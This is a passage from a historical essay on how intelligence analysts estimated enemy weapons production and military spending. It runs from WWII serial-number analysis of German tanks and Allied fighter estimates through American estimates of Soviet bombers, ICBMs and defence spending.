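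### How close the estimates came

After the war, Ruggles and Brodie compared the tank estimates with the records of Albert Speer's ministry, which ran German war production. The conventional estimates in the table come from an August 1942 document that gave the combined view of American and British intelligence.

| Month | Serial-number estimate | Conventional estimate | German records | Ratio, serial numbers | Ratio, conventional |
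|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 | 1.39 | 8.20 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 | 0.90 | 5.72 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 | 0.96 | 4.53 |

The comparison slightly favours the serial-number estimates, because the analysts did not start until 1943 and were estimating production from months long past. They became faster, and by January 1945 they knew how many Panthers Germany had built in November and could estimate output of the V-2 ballistic missile with a lag of about two weeks.

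The method worked largely because German industry needed the serial numbers. Inspectors used them to trace faulty equipment to its factory, and repair depots used them to order the right spare parts. From 1940 Germany replaced manufacturers' names on tanks with three-letter codes, but it left the serial numbers in order. The codes also hid the manufacturers poorly. Krupp's works at Magdeburg filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped the code on them, so analysts could still recognise the plates.

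The serial numbers also left less room for the analysts' expectations to affect the estimates. An analyst who believed that German industry was unbeatable and one who thought it was collapsing would both get 74 from the four tanks in the example. A tank's chassis, engine and gearbox each had a separate series of numbers, so an error in the estimate from one series was likely to make it disagree with the others.

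### What defeats the method

Some estimates failed because the serial numbers analysts used did not reflect the total output of finished weapons. For the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that carried a bomb, they used component serial numbers to estimate that Germany had produced 18,000 in June and July 1944. Germany probably finished no more than 6,000, because it lacked the sheet metal to assemble the rest. The first report on the V-2 estimated that Germany had built at least 670 by mid-September 1944, when the true total was 1,900. It missed the test rockets, which had a separate series of serial numbers and never landed in England or Belgium. The next four V-2 estimates were all within 17 percent of the true totals.

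Analysts also missed 71 percent of the assault guns that Germany built in 1942. The teams who copied markings in the field preferred tanks, and one collector was known as "Panther-happy". At the time, a separate study of gun numbers showed the true level of production, but the analysts did not adopt its figures.

A state that knew about serial-number analysis could defeat it by giving each weapon a random number from a list much longer than its planned production. Analysts could then learn nothing about the total from the highest number they saw. However, the army could no longer recall a faulty batch or order spares by a range of numbers, and would have to look up every item in a secret register. Starting at an arbitrary number or leaving gaps is less effective, since analysts can detect both with a large enough sample.

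Above all, the method requires a sample of serial numbers. The London analysts got theirs from battlefields and crash sites, and would have had very few to study during a peacetime build-up.

### What Germany thought its enemies could build

Conventional Allied estimates of tank output were much too high, but German estimates of enemy strength were usually too low. The largest error was in the count of Soviet tanks. Before Germany invaded in June 1941, its army estimated that the Soviet Union had about 10,000 tanks. This was 43% of the true number, about 23,000, although many of those were obsolete or under repair.

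On 4 June 1942 Hitler visited Marshal Mannerheim, the Finnish commander-in-chief, and a Finnish radio engineer secretly recorded part of their conversation. Hitler said that if anyone had told him a state could field 35,000 tanks, he would have called that person mad. This figure was about 50 percent higher than the number of tanks the Soviet Union had when Germany invaded. He also said that his forces had destroyed more than 34,000 tanks, so he was probably confusing the original stock with later losses, which included tanks built after the invasion.

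Some Germans had seen better figures. Heinz Guderian, a tank general, recalled that intelligence reports in 1937 had put Soviet strength at 17,000 tanks. He published a cautious figure of 10,000, and the chief of the general staff still objected. Franz Halder, who held that post until September 1942, wrote that Hitler flew into a rage when he heard a report that Soviet factories were making at least 1,200 tanks a month. The average in 1942 was about 2,000. Both generals wrote after Germany had lost and had good reason to blame other people, but both accounts say that low figures were more welcome than high ones.

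Germany made a similar mistake about British aircraft in 1940. The main German study of British air power, Study Blue, came from the air force's small intelligence department under Colonel Josef Schmid. *Unrealistic expectations* (Pinhorn, 2020) lists its chief sources as published maps and handbooks, newspaper articles and a book on British industry that the department had ordered from a London bookshop. Schmid reported about 500 British bombers, close to the true 536, but only 200 front-line fighters, when Britain had more than 600. This comparison may be a little unfair to Schmid, because work on the study began in 1939 and Britain was adding fighters quickly.

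Production estimates were also too low. In July 1940 German air intelligence thought that Britain was building 180 to 300 fighters a month, when it was building nearly 500. Such errors accumulate, so an observer who underestimates output by 200 a month will underestimate the stock by 400 after two months, even with a perfect count of losses. Germany also overestimated British losses, because its pilots claimed many more victories than they had won. By early September Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, was insisting that Britain was down to its last 150 fighters. Hitler then turned the bombers against London, which gave the British fighter squadrons time to recover. Over the whole of 1940, Britain built 15,049 aircraft and Germany between about 10,200 and 10,800, depending on the count.

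The British expansion would have been hard to detect by counting squadrons. Ritchie explains in *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41* that earlier British programmes had aimed at a certain first-line strength by a certain date. In 1938 the government instead started a programme meant to give industry the capacity to build 2,000 aircraft a month by the end of 1941. It brought in car makers to multiply aircraft engine output. Much of this investment would have added nothing to the number of aircraft on RAF airfields in 1939.

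Poor access explains much of these German errors. Foreigners could see little of Soviet industry, and the German aircraft that secretly photographed the western Soviet Union before the invasion could not reach the factories in the Urals. Germany had few useful human sources in either country, and in Britain the security service caught or took control of almost every German agent.

But German leaders also rejected good information when they had it. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), based on postwar interviews with German officials and searches of their records, found that Hitler had accurate figures for American aircraft programmes, but that he and Göring dismissed them as impossible. The United States published a great deal about its industry, so secrecy cannot explain this error. It can probably be explained by contempt for American industry, together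 with the habit Pinhorn describes of writing intelligence reports to please their readers.

### Allied estimates of German fighter output

In 1944 the Allies underestimated German aircraft production. Most German factories had worked a single shift until then and could have made at least twice as many aircraft, but the air force had not asked for more. Erhard Milch, who was in charge of aircraft procurement, recalled complaining at a meeting in 1942 that the air force wanted only 360 fighters a month. Its chief of staff answered that he would not know what to do with any more. Germany adopted much larger programmes in August and October 1943, and the factories turned out the additional aircraft in the first half of 1944.

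By then Allied bombers were attacking the aircraft industry, and analysts were trying to estimate its remaining output. The table compares their figures with German records. The half-yearly averages are from *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history, and the figures for the whole of 1944 are from the US Strategic Bombing Survey. The January estimate is from a British despatch in The Gazette, the government's official journal.

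| Period | What it measured | Allied estimate | German records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 1943 | Single-engine fighters per month | 645 | 851 | 0.76 |
| January 1944 | Single-engine fighters | 650 | 1,315 | 0.49 |
| January–June 1944 | Single-engine fighters per month | 655 | 1,581 | 0.41 |
| All of 1944 | Aircraft of all types | 22,440 | 39,807 | 0.56 |

The Allies thought that fighter output had barely changed between the two half-years, but it was doubling about every seven months. They had good information about German plans. The totals in the despatch imply that Germany had planned to build 1,415 single-engine fighters in January, close to the 1,421 in the actual German programme from the month before. But the Allies believed that bombing had held the factories to 46 percent of their target, although the factories had met about 93 percent of it.

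In the last week of February 1944, British and American bombers attacked the German aircraft industry more heavily than before. The Americans damaged or destroyed 75 percent of the buildings at plants that made 90 percent of its aircraft. Photographs showed this damage accurately, and analysts expected output to fall with it. But machine tools often survived under the rubble, and workers could dig them out and restart them. At the main Messerschmitt works at Augsburg, bombs destroyed about thirty buildings and damaged nearly a third of the machine tools, yet the plant was back in full production in little more than a month. American commanders thought such plants were finished, so they often failed to send the bombers back.

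In spring 1944, TIME's *World Invasion Pitch* quoted a statement that German fighter production in March had been lower than in August 1942 and would fall again in April. German records show that factories built 430 single-engine fighters in July 1942, barely a quarter of the monthly average for the first half of 1944. At least some analysts were beginning to notice the problem. A wartime paper, *Effect of the Allied Bombing Offensive in Weakening German Resistance to "Overlord"*, called the information for April and May unsatisfactory and its own estimates entirely tentative. It estimated that German factories had delivered more operational aircraft in April than in March, despite the bombing.

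### Dispersal

Germany was also dispersing its factories over many small sites. Focke-Wulf began moving work out of Bremen after the British raids of 1940 and 1941. Messerschmitt started in earnest after a heavy raid on its Regensburg plant in August 1943, and the government ordered the whole aircraft industry to disperse in February 1944. Officials planned to split 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, and had reached about 300 by the end of the war. Between April and August 1944 they spread 51 engine plants over 249 locations. The new sites included textile mills and tram depots.

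The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Allied intelligence on the industry was reasonably good until a month or two after the February order. After that, analysts could seldom identify more than the outlines of each company's network. Low-level photographic flights might have found more of the sites, but German fighters and anti-aircraft guns usually made them too dangerous. Dispersal therefore explains part of the Allied error in the spring and summer of 1944, but not most of the error in January, when the industry was still fairly concentrated and analysts were already missing half of the fighters it produced.

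The best-hidden plants were in forests. At Horgau, near Augsburg, 845 people worked in two shifts on parts of the Me 262 jet fighter, in 21 green-roofed wooden buildings under a closed canopy. Messerschmitt built more than a dozen such sites, and the Allies never found the exact location of any. But the company used the nearby motorway as a runway for the finished jets. Photo interpreters spotted this, and Allied fighters destroyed many of the jets parked half hidden along the road. The forest factories were small, and they opened so late in the war that they tested concealment only briefly.

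Forest plants were also cheap. The one at Gauting took two months to build and cost 700,000 reichsmarks for 60,000 square feet of production space. An underground plant at Kematen cost over four million, and after ten months it had only 27,000 square feet and was still unfinished. Per square foot, it cost about thirteen times as much as Gauting. Kematen's one advantage was that it lost no working time to air raids, while Gauting lost 50 hours a month.

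Dispersal made the industry less efficient. One of its directors estimated that it needed 20 percent more workers for tasks such as transport, inspection and handling materials. The industry had to divide its experienced managers among more sites, production runs became shorter, and toolmakers could not equip so many small plants fast enough. Moving engine production into tunnels at Nordhausen set Junkers back by three months.

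The survey estimated that bombing reduced German aircraft production by about 18,000 between July 1943 and December 1944, when Germany built about 53,000. It attributed roughly half of the loss, or 9,000 aircraft, to dispersal and the resulting inefficiency. That is about 13 percent of the 71,000 aircraft that Germany might otherwise have built. This is a rough counterfactual estimate, and the survey thought that bombing would probably have reduced production by at least as much if the industry had stayed where it was.

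Dispersed factories also depended on transport. Parts for one aircraft might come from plants several hundred miles apart, and from the autumn of 1944 Allied attacks on railways and roads increasingly stopped them from reaching the assembly lines. In response, Germany tried to reunite production underground or in huge concrete bunkers. Daimler-Benz moved part of its engine production into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, where damp air corroded the machines and bombs kept cutting off the local power. Its managers concluded that an underground factory could work properly during air attacks only if it had its own power, water, forge and foundry, and assembled its own engines.

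## American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles

Early in the Cold War, American analysts lacked most of the sources that had worked against Germany. They had few captured weapons whose serial numbers they could record, and few agents because of the Soviet police. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes a country in which soldiers were everywhere but outsiders saw almost nothing of the bases and arms factories, except on occasions the government controlled, such as the annual May Day parade.

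The American agencies issued their formal joint judgements as National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). An NIE on Soviet forces usually gave an estimate of current forces and a forecast for the next few years. The government has declassified many NIEs, so historians can check the estimates and the forecasts separately.

### From ten bombers to a forecast of 800

In 1955 ten M-4 jet bombers, which Western analysts called Bisons, flew past a reviewing stand in Moscow. They then circled back in different formations, and foreign observers thought they had seen at least 20 aircraft. Air forces can't normally fly all their aircraft at once, so analysts reasoned that 20 in the air implied up to 40 in total. The ten over Moscow were probably all the Bisons in existence, which would make the estimate of 40 four times the actual number.

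Analysts then inferred from these aircraft what Soviet factories were producing. They had expected Soviet industry to develop heavy bombers in stages and to reach mass production at the end of the decade. In 1954 they forecast about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. Forty Bisons in 1955 suggested that mass production had begun years early. That July the Soviets also displayed three Bears, a heavy bomber with turboprop engines, and analysts concluded that the Bear was in series production too. In an August 1956 NIE, the agencies forecast about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957, and about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960.

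To get from 220 bombers to 800 in three years, the plants would have had to deliver about 16 a month, and nobody had seen them produce at anything like that rate. The forecast depended on what analysts thought Soviet leaders would order. An NIE of March 1956 said in its foreword that the evidence was incomplete and that the estimate relied partly on judgements of how Soviet leaders might see their own needs. The analysts reasoned that Moscow would want to be able to destroy American nuclear forces and would have to rely mainly on aircraft for this until at least 1959. They therefore expected its plants to build many long-range bombers. They added that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead, which is what it did.

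Most of the error came from this assumption about the plants. The Soviet Union never had more than 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 fitted out as refuelling tankers, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The forecast of 800 was therefore at least 600 too high. A correct count at the fly-past would have removed only 30 aircraft, although it might also have made analysts less certain that mass production had begun.

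### The U-2 and the Moscow plant

The U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, made five flights over the Soviet Union in June and July 1956. The US Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers. The C&E Museum's *Metz, France* recounts that the July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and that interpreters found no Bisons at any of them. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* points out that this alone was weak evidence about production. The bombers might have been at other bases or still at the factory.

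Evidence from the factory put a firmer limit on the number. According to CIA (1965), Plant 23 at Fili, in Moscow, was the only producer of the Bison, so its output was the whole country's output. The CIA's *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* measured the plant, and other analysts tracked the finished aircraft that observers saw there. In 1956 the CIA cut its production estimate to at most 27 Bisons by the end of 1955 and 56 by June 1956, partly because observers had seen so few at the plant.

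By May 1957 the agencies had a much better count. The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) put 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears in Soviet units, about a third of the number forecast for that summer. CIA officials now doubted the forecast of 800, but they saw signs that Plant 23 was speeding up and wanted several more months of evidence before making a new forecast.

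*Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* gave the White House a comparison of the next two forecasts. In November 1957 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers in 1959. In December 1958 they expected 100 to 150, and by then they believed that the Soviet Union had decided against a rapid build-up with its existing models. It took the agencies almost two and a half years after the U-2 flights to get the forecast roughly right.

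Washington had meanwhile acted on the higher estimates. Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown* reports that in 1956 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson raised the production goal for the American B-52 bomber from 17 a month to 20. The next year he cut it to 15 and said American intelligence had overestimated Soviet production.

Soviet factories did build large numbers of jet medium bombers, which could hit targets in Europe and Asia but not most of those in America. Until early 1957 the agencies expected this force to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. They overestimated the number of tankers that would have helped such bombers reach the United States. In 1954 they forecast 850 by 1959, but the Soviets acquired about 70. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent shares one's own priorities. American planners cared most about attacks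 on America and assumed that Soviet planners did too.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Until then, American analysts had expected the Soviets to have their first working ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which turned out to be about right. In December 1957 the analysts forecast that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961.

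The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter (1975) record in *Closing the Missile Gap* that two CIA officials examined his claims that June and accepted mass production as a fact. Still, dismissing everything he said would have been a mistake. In January 1960 he put Soviet military manpower at 3.6 million, about 700,000 below the American estimate. The agencies reviewed the evidence and found him substantially correct.

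Test launches were harder to fake because American radar and listening stations could follow them. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959. By August there had been only 15, and the panel concluded the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. But the panel still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962.

In a National Intelligence Estimate approved in February 1960, the agencies again estimated Soviet forces from factory output. For missiles on launchers, they based the low forecast on the output of one plant and the high forecast on the output of two. Because Moscow was still testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, they also assumed that it would deploy the missile in large numbers. But the SS-6 was enormous, it needed elaborate launch facilities, and crews could not leave its supercooled fuel in the missile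 for long. Soviet leaders had decided to build only a handful of launchers and wait for a better missile, so even a perfect estimate of what the plants could make would have given the wrong number of missiles on launchers.

That spring, interagency working groups reviewed all the evidence. They examined about 95 possible launcher sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. They also studied about 50 factories. According to CIA (1960), the group on production found no direct evidence of the programme's size or future pace.

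The CIA and the Air Force drew different conclusions from the lack of evidence. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's research on missile production, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 ICBMs might need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. He concluded that such an effort ought to have left signs. The Air Force thought the signs existed and American intelligence had missed them. This was possible, since the U-2 had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the suspected sites, and the flights ended.

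The agencies disagreed most in the NIE of August 1960. The Air Force forecast that the Soviets would have 700 ICBMs in mid-1963, the Director of Central Intelligence forecast 400, and the Army and Navy forecast 200. The actual number was 91. Most of the agencies agreed that the Soviets had only about ten at the time of the estimate, but they disagreed about Soviet aims. The Air Force believed that Moscow was seeking decisive superiority, while the others thought it would settle for enough missiles to deter an attack or to strike first if it saw one coming. Parkinson and Potter add that the 36 dissenting footnotes supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

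### Corona and the revision of September 1961

Corona was a secret American satellite that took photographs on film and dropped it back to Earth in a capsule. Its first successful camera mission, in August 1960, carried 20 pounds of film. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but each mission covered far more ground. The August film contained no direct evidence of ICBM deployment. In December another mission photographed a launch site at Plesetsk, in northern Russia. Improved pictures from June and July 1961 showed two ICBM complexes.

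Analysts could count Soviet launchers in satellite photographs, but they needed other sources to help explain why there were so few. In October 1960 Moscow Radio announced that the commander of the Soviet missile forces had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights to Tyuratam from Moscow and Dnepropetrovsk, and then a three-month halt in tests. Clandestine sources later reported an explosion that had killed or injured hundreds. The analysts gradually worked out that a new type of ICBM had blown up before its first flight, which meant the SS-6 would soon have a successor. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was spying for Britain and the United States, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had practically no ICBMs.

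The agencies were slow to accept this. In June 1961 they still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. They said they could not tell whether the evidence was thin because of gaps in their coverage and good Soviet security, or because there was little to find. On 21 September they lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25. The table compares NIE forecasts with later revisions and the actual numbers.

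| What and when | Forecast | Revision | Actual | Ratio, forecast | Ratio, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, 1959–60 | 800 (Aug 1956) | 100–150 (Dec 1958) | 200 at most | 4.0 or more | 0.5 or more |
| ICBM launchers, mid-1960 | 35 (Feb 1960) | 10 (Aug 1960) | 4 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | 140–200 (Feb 1960) | 10–25 (Sept 1961) | 4 | 35–50 | 2.5–6.3 |
| ICBM launchers, mid-1962 | 250–350 (Feb 1960) | 100–200 (June 1961) | 38 | 6.6–9.2 | 2.6–5.3 |
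| ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | 350–450 (Feb 1960) | 150–300 (June 1961) | 91 | 3.8–4.9 | 1.6–3.3 |

The ICBM figures come from Parkinson and Potter, and the actual numbers come from a later American analysis of the whole Soviet programme. The bomber total includes tankers. The ratios for mid-1961 look very bad partly because the true number was so small. The September revision was wrong by at most 21 launchers, while the February 1960 forecast was wrong by up to 196.

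### Forecasts that ran low

While they were overestimating ICBMs, the agencies underestimated the shorter-range missiles that Moscow was building to hit Europe and Asia. In February 1960 they expected 250 launchers by mid-1961 and no more after that. They raised the expected peak to between 350 and 450 in September 1961, and to between 550 and 650 in July 1962. Their March 1963 forecast of 700 to 750 was right, as the force peaked at 709. But when they made that forecast, the Soviets had already finished about 600 launchers and were building another 75, which together made up about 95 percent of the peak force.

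Corona was working for most of this time and gave analysts a good idea of what the Soviets had built and begun to build, but they still had to guess how many more sites Moscow would start. An estimate of the early 1960s, since published by the State Department, attributed the size of the force to Moscow's emphasis on Europe and perhaps to a wish for enough launchers that some would survive an attack.

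Forecasts of Soviet ICBM numbers soon became too low as well. The number of launchers levelled off at 209 between 1963 and 1965, and then a new build-up began, much of it in silos (hardened underground launch shafts). By 1971 there were about 1,450 launchers, the force having doubled roughly every two years. In an estimate from about the end of 1961, American analysts had forecast several hundred launchers for 1964 to 1967. They thought it unlikely that Moscow would try to build the very large force it would need to attack all of America's hardened missile sites.

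In June 1961 the Air Force forecast 1,450 launchers for 1966, a number the Soviets reached five years late. This does little to vindicate its method, because the Air Force expected rapid growth from the start, first with the SS-6 and then with its successors, whereas the Soviets deployed few missiles for several years and many after that. Anyone who relied on the forecast in 1963 would have expected about 550 launchers that summer, six times the real number.

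### The CIA's reviews of its record

The collection that includes Garthoff's commentary also reprints two official reviews of the forecasts. In one, from 1976, three reviewers examined the NIEs on Soviet strategic forces from 1966 to 1975. They judged separately how well the agencies had detected new weapons, followed their deployment and forecast the size and quality of future forces.

The agencies did well at detection. They usually identified a new weapon and its main features soon after tests began and well before it entered service. They also generally tracked deployment well, except in the mid-1960s, when they had trouble before the full scale of the ICBM build-up became clear. After that they had recurring but minor disagreements over matters such as how many silos were under construction, which narrowed as satellite pictures improved.

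American analysts could count Soviet silos accurately and still not know their purpose. In 1967 the Soviets began to deploy some SS-11 missiles, which had the range to reach the United States, in silos that pointed them at China or Europe. The analysts had already counted these missiles but did not work out where they were aimed until the early 1970s, several years after deployment began.

The reviewers found that the worst forecasting failure was underestimating the number of ICBM silos the Soviets would build. They thought their colleagues had given too much weight to the difficulty of catching up with the United States and too little to the political and military pressure in Moscow to keep building. This was probably partly because the analysts themselves saw little military value in going far beyond equality. Some forecasts were too high. The agencies had expected the Soviets to extend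 their ballistic missile defences beyond Moscow, but they did not.

The CIA's 1989 review compared the annual forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces with what the Soviets later deployed. The forecasts were too high in the early 1960s and then missed the build-up that followed. During the 1970s, forecasts of the total number of missiles and bombers became accurate. The review attributes this mainly to the American-Soviet arms control talks, which capped the total. Analysts assumed that the Soviets would stay within the cap, so they no longer had to guess how many missiles and bombers the Soviets wanted.

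Forecasts were still poor on matters the talks did not settle. In 1975 the agencies predicted that over 90 percent of the Soviet missiles and bombers in service in 1985 would be new, but the actual share was below 60 percent. Every NIE from 1974 to 1986 greatly overestimated how quickly new weapons would replace old ones. Of 17 new weapons, the agencies expected ten to enter service earlier than they did, six at about the right time and one too late. One cause was that analysts based their forecasts on the rapid deployment of the late 1960s, a pace the Soviets never came close to again. British observers had made a similar mistake about German aircraft production in 1938.

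An accurate total could also hide errors that cancelled out. In the mid-1970s the agencies forecast the number of Soviet nuclear weapons fairly well because they made two opposite mistakes. They expected submarine missiles to carry about half as many warheads as the Soviets gave them, but expected new missiles with several warheads each to arrive much faster than they did.

Both reviews compared old forecasts with what the agencies later knew about Soviet forces, so they left out any weapons the agencies had not yet discovered. The 1989 reviewers recommended checking each new forecast against all those of the previous ten years, because small annual corrections can hide a persistent error in one direction.

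## Soviet arms factories and military spending, 1965–1991

American analysts could count Soviet missile silos in satellite pictures, but most other Soviet weapons came from factories that the analysts could only photograph from outside. The CIA estimated the factories' output by measuring the buildings and counting finished weapons. It then estimated what the weapons cost, partly to combine different kinds, such as tanks and submarines, into one total, and partly because spending might show how much of the Soviet economy the leaders were willing to give to the armed forces.

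### Floor space and finished weapons

Floor-space analysis starts with an overhead photograph of a plant. Interpreters measure each roof and use the building's shadow to judge its height and likely number of storeys. They leave out areas that look like offices or boiler houses, then multiply the remaining floor space by the output per square metre of a similar plant whose production they know, often one in their own country.

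Suppose a Soviet tank plant has 200,000 square metres of production space, and a comparable American plant builds one tank a year for every 200 square metres. Based on floor space, the Soviet plant would build an estimated 1,000 tanks a year. But a plant that looks the same from above could build 2,000 if it works two shifts and the American plant works only one, or 500 if it works one shift and half of its halls make tractors.

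Soviet preparations for war made such estimates harder. Shlykov (2006), in *Back into the Future, Or Cold War Lessons for Russia*, describes how arms plants stored materials, parts and equipment for weapons that they would make only in wartime. Vitaly Shlykov was an officer in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, before he became a Russian defence official. He writes that as late as June 1991 the government agreed to compensate enterprises for the cost of keeping up their wartime capacity. An analyst who assumed that these plants used all their space would have overestimated their peacetime output. They could also have underestimated wartime output, because the Soviets designed tractors and motor vehicles so that key parts would also serve in tanks and aircraft, which made tractor plants part of the arms industry in a war.

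Counting finished weapons helps show how much of its space a plant is using. Analysts can look for new tanks on railway wagons, or for new aircraft on a factory airfield, as they did at the Moscow bomber plant in 1956. They can also estimate output from the number of weapons in army units, but they then need to know how many old weapons the army has scrapped. For example, if an army's stock grows from 50,000 tanks to 51,000 in a year and it scraps 1,000, its factories have built 2,000, but an analyst who misses the scrapping will report only 1,000.

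### The building-block method

The CIA estimated Soviet military spending using what became known as the building-block method. Analysts listed what the armed forces bought or used in a year, from tanks and aircraft to fuel and soldiers' pay. They multiplied the quantity of each item by its estimated price and added up the results.

The table shows how this works for an imaginary country that buys only tanks and aircraft. At first, analysts think a tank costs 200,000 roubles and an aircraft 3 million. They later learn that the true prices are 400,000 and 5.5 million, and that the country bought 100 more tanks than they had counted.

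| Item | First estimate | With corrected prices | With corrected prices and counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 million | 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 million | 1,100 × 0.4 = 440 million |
| Aircraft | 100 × 3 = 300 million | 100 × 5.5 = 550 million | 100 × 5.5 = 550 million |
| Total | 500 million | 950 million | 990 million |

The estimate has nearly doubled, but 450 million of the 490 million increase, or 92 percent, comes from the prices, and the army itself is almost the same as before.

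Soviet prices were hard to discover and interpret. John Hines, a researcher on a Pentagon study, interviewed Soviet officers and officials around the end of the Cold War. In a record Hines published in *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, Shlykov said that the arms industry received subsidies for heat and raw materials, and guaranteed deliveries, which he considered the biggest subsidy of all. A tank's official price could therefore be well below what it cost the country. Colonel Petr Lapunov of the General Staff told Hines that the Defence Ministry controlled only about 20 billion roubles a year, for pay, housing and upkeep, while the arms industry controlled the money for developing and making weapons. A spy who obtained the ministry's complete budget would therefore still have missed most of the cost of the weapons.

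The CIA calculated Soviet military spending in both dollars and roubles. The dollar estimate was the cost of reproducing the Soviet forces at American prices and wages. It allowed a rough comparison between the two countries, but it valued a badly paid Soviet conscript at an American soldier's wage. The rouble estimate was the cost to the Soviet Union, which analysts needed to work out the burden on its economy.

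The Pentagon relied heavily on the dollar estimates. In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, Noren cites 1960s studies of whether the United States could protect itself from a Soviet nuclear attack. According to these studies, for every extra dollar the Soviets spent on attacking forces, the United States would have had to spend three to protect 70 percent of its industry.

Analysts also used cost estimates to test forecasts of Soviet production. CIA economists once objected to the numbers of fighters and missiles in a National Intelligence Estimate on air defence, because building them would have required the Soviet bloc to slow the growth of its heavy industry and expand its electronics industry far more than anyone expected. Such a check could be useful against forecasts like those of the bomber and missile gaps, because output that looks possible at one plant may require more steel,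 electronics or labour than the whole country can spare.

### The 1976 revision

In May 1976 the CIA published new estimates of Soviet military spending in roubles after receiving an unusually large amount of new information. The table gives Noren's figures in constant 1970 prices. Gross national product (GNP) is roughly the value of everything a country produces in a year.

| | Earlier estimate | 1976 estimate |
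|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970 | 29 billion roubles | 40–50 billion roubles |
| Spending in 1975 | 34 billion roubles | 55–60 billion roubles |
| Growth per year | 3 percent | 4–5 percent |
| Share of GNP | less than 8 percent | 11–13 percent |

On these figures, the revision raised the estimate for 1975 by 62 to 76 percent, although people often say it doubled. About nine-tenths of the increase came from a better understanding of prices and costs. Even if the rest came entirely from military programmes that analysts had missed or underestimated, these added at most 2.6 billion roubles to the old figure of 34 billion, or less than 8 percent.

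The CIA therefore said that the revision did not affect its view of the size or capabilities of Soviet forces. The dollar estimate hardly changed either, because it depended on American prices. But the Soviet Union was giving up much more to pay for its forces than analysts had thought. This implied that its arms factories were less efficient than they had seemed, and that its leaders would accept a heavier burden.

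Many people in Washington remained doubtful of the CIA's estimates of Soviet military spending. James Schlesinger, CIA director and then defense secretary between 1973 and 1975, told Hines that the agency had grossly underestimated the spending until he insisted on a correction. David Chu, a senior Pentagon official, told a panel of outside experts that distrust of the estimates was growing, especially when the CIA expressed them as a share of GNP. James Locher, who worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained to the same panel about sudden large changes in the estimates, like the one in 1976.

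The critics were right that the CIA had been badly wrong about prices for years, but the revision was not evidence that the agency had overlooked a large part of the Soviet arms industry. The old weapons counts needed little change, so a rival that cared mainly about how many tanks it might face could still have used them.

### The slowdown that analysts missed

The next large error was an overestimate. In 1977 the CIA expected Soviet military spending to keep growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. A large study in April 1981 drew on more than 40 research projects and reached much the same conclusion. Its analysts looked at the weapons Soviet designers were developing and at what the armed forces seemed to need, and judged that spending would have to rise throughout the 1980s.

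The Soviets stopped increasing their purchases of new weapons in about 1976. CIA analysts recognised this when they reviewed the estimates in 1982, and the agency announced it in 1983, a detection lag of six or seven years. An analyst who assumes that purchases are growing by 4.5 percent a year when they are flat will overestimate them by 36 percent after seven years.

The agency published the correction only after its staff had carefully reviewed the physical quantities behind the spending figures. According to Noren, senior people in the CIA and the Defense Department strongly resisted it. President Reagan was expanding the American armed forces at the time, and the Soviet build-up was a major reason.

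Analysts then suggested that purchases had levelled off because of technical delays, shortages of energy and raw materials, overloaded railways, and perhaps a decision to spend less. One draft paper, which the CIA never issued, argued that Soviet leaders had probably built the slowdown into their five-year plan for 1976–80. The cause mattered because Soviet leaders might still want a larger army if shortages had held purchases back, but might not if they had planned the slowdown.

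Later in the 1980s, CIA analysts used evidence about the economy to judge Soviet intentions. In 1986 the agency's Office of Soviet Analysis tried to record a dissent from an NIE that forecast large new nuclear forces. It argued that the cost would conflict with the new Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's plans to revive the economy. In June 1988 the same office said there was a good chance he would cut military spending without waiting for an agreement with the West. That December he announced large cuts in the Soviet armed forces.

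### The argument over the Soviet economy

After the Soviet Union broke up, critics such as Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan and the economist Nicholas Eberstadt accused the CIA of misjudging the Soviet economy. The *New York Times* wrote in 1995 that the agency had mistaken an economic wreck for an economic power.

An error of this kind would also distort the estimated military burden. If a country spends 60 billion roubles on its forces and has a GNP of 300 billion, the burden is 20 percent. An analyst who puts GNP at 500 billion would estimate the burden at 12 percent, even with the right number of tanks at the right prices.

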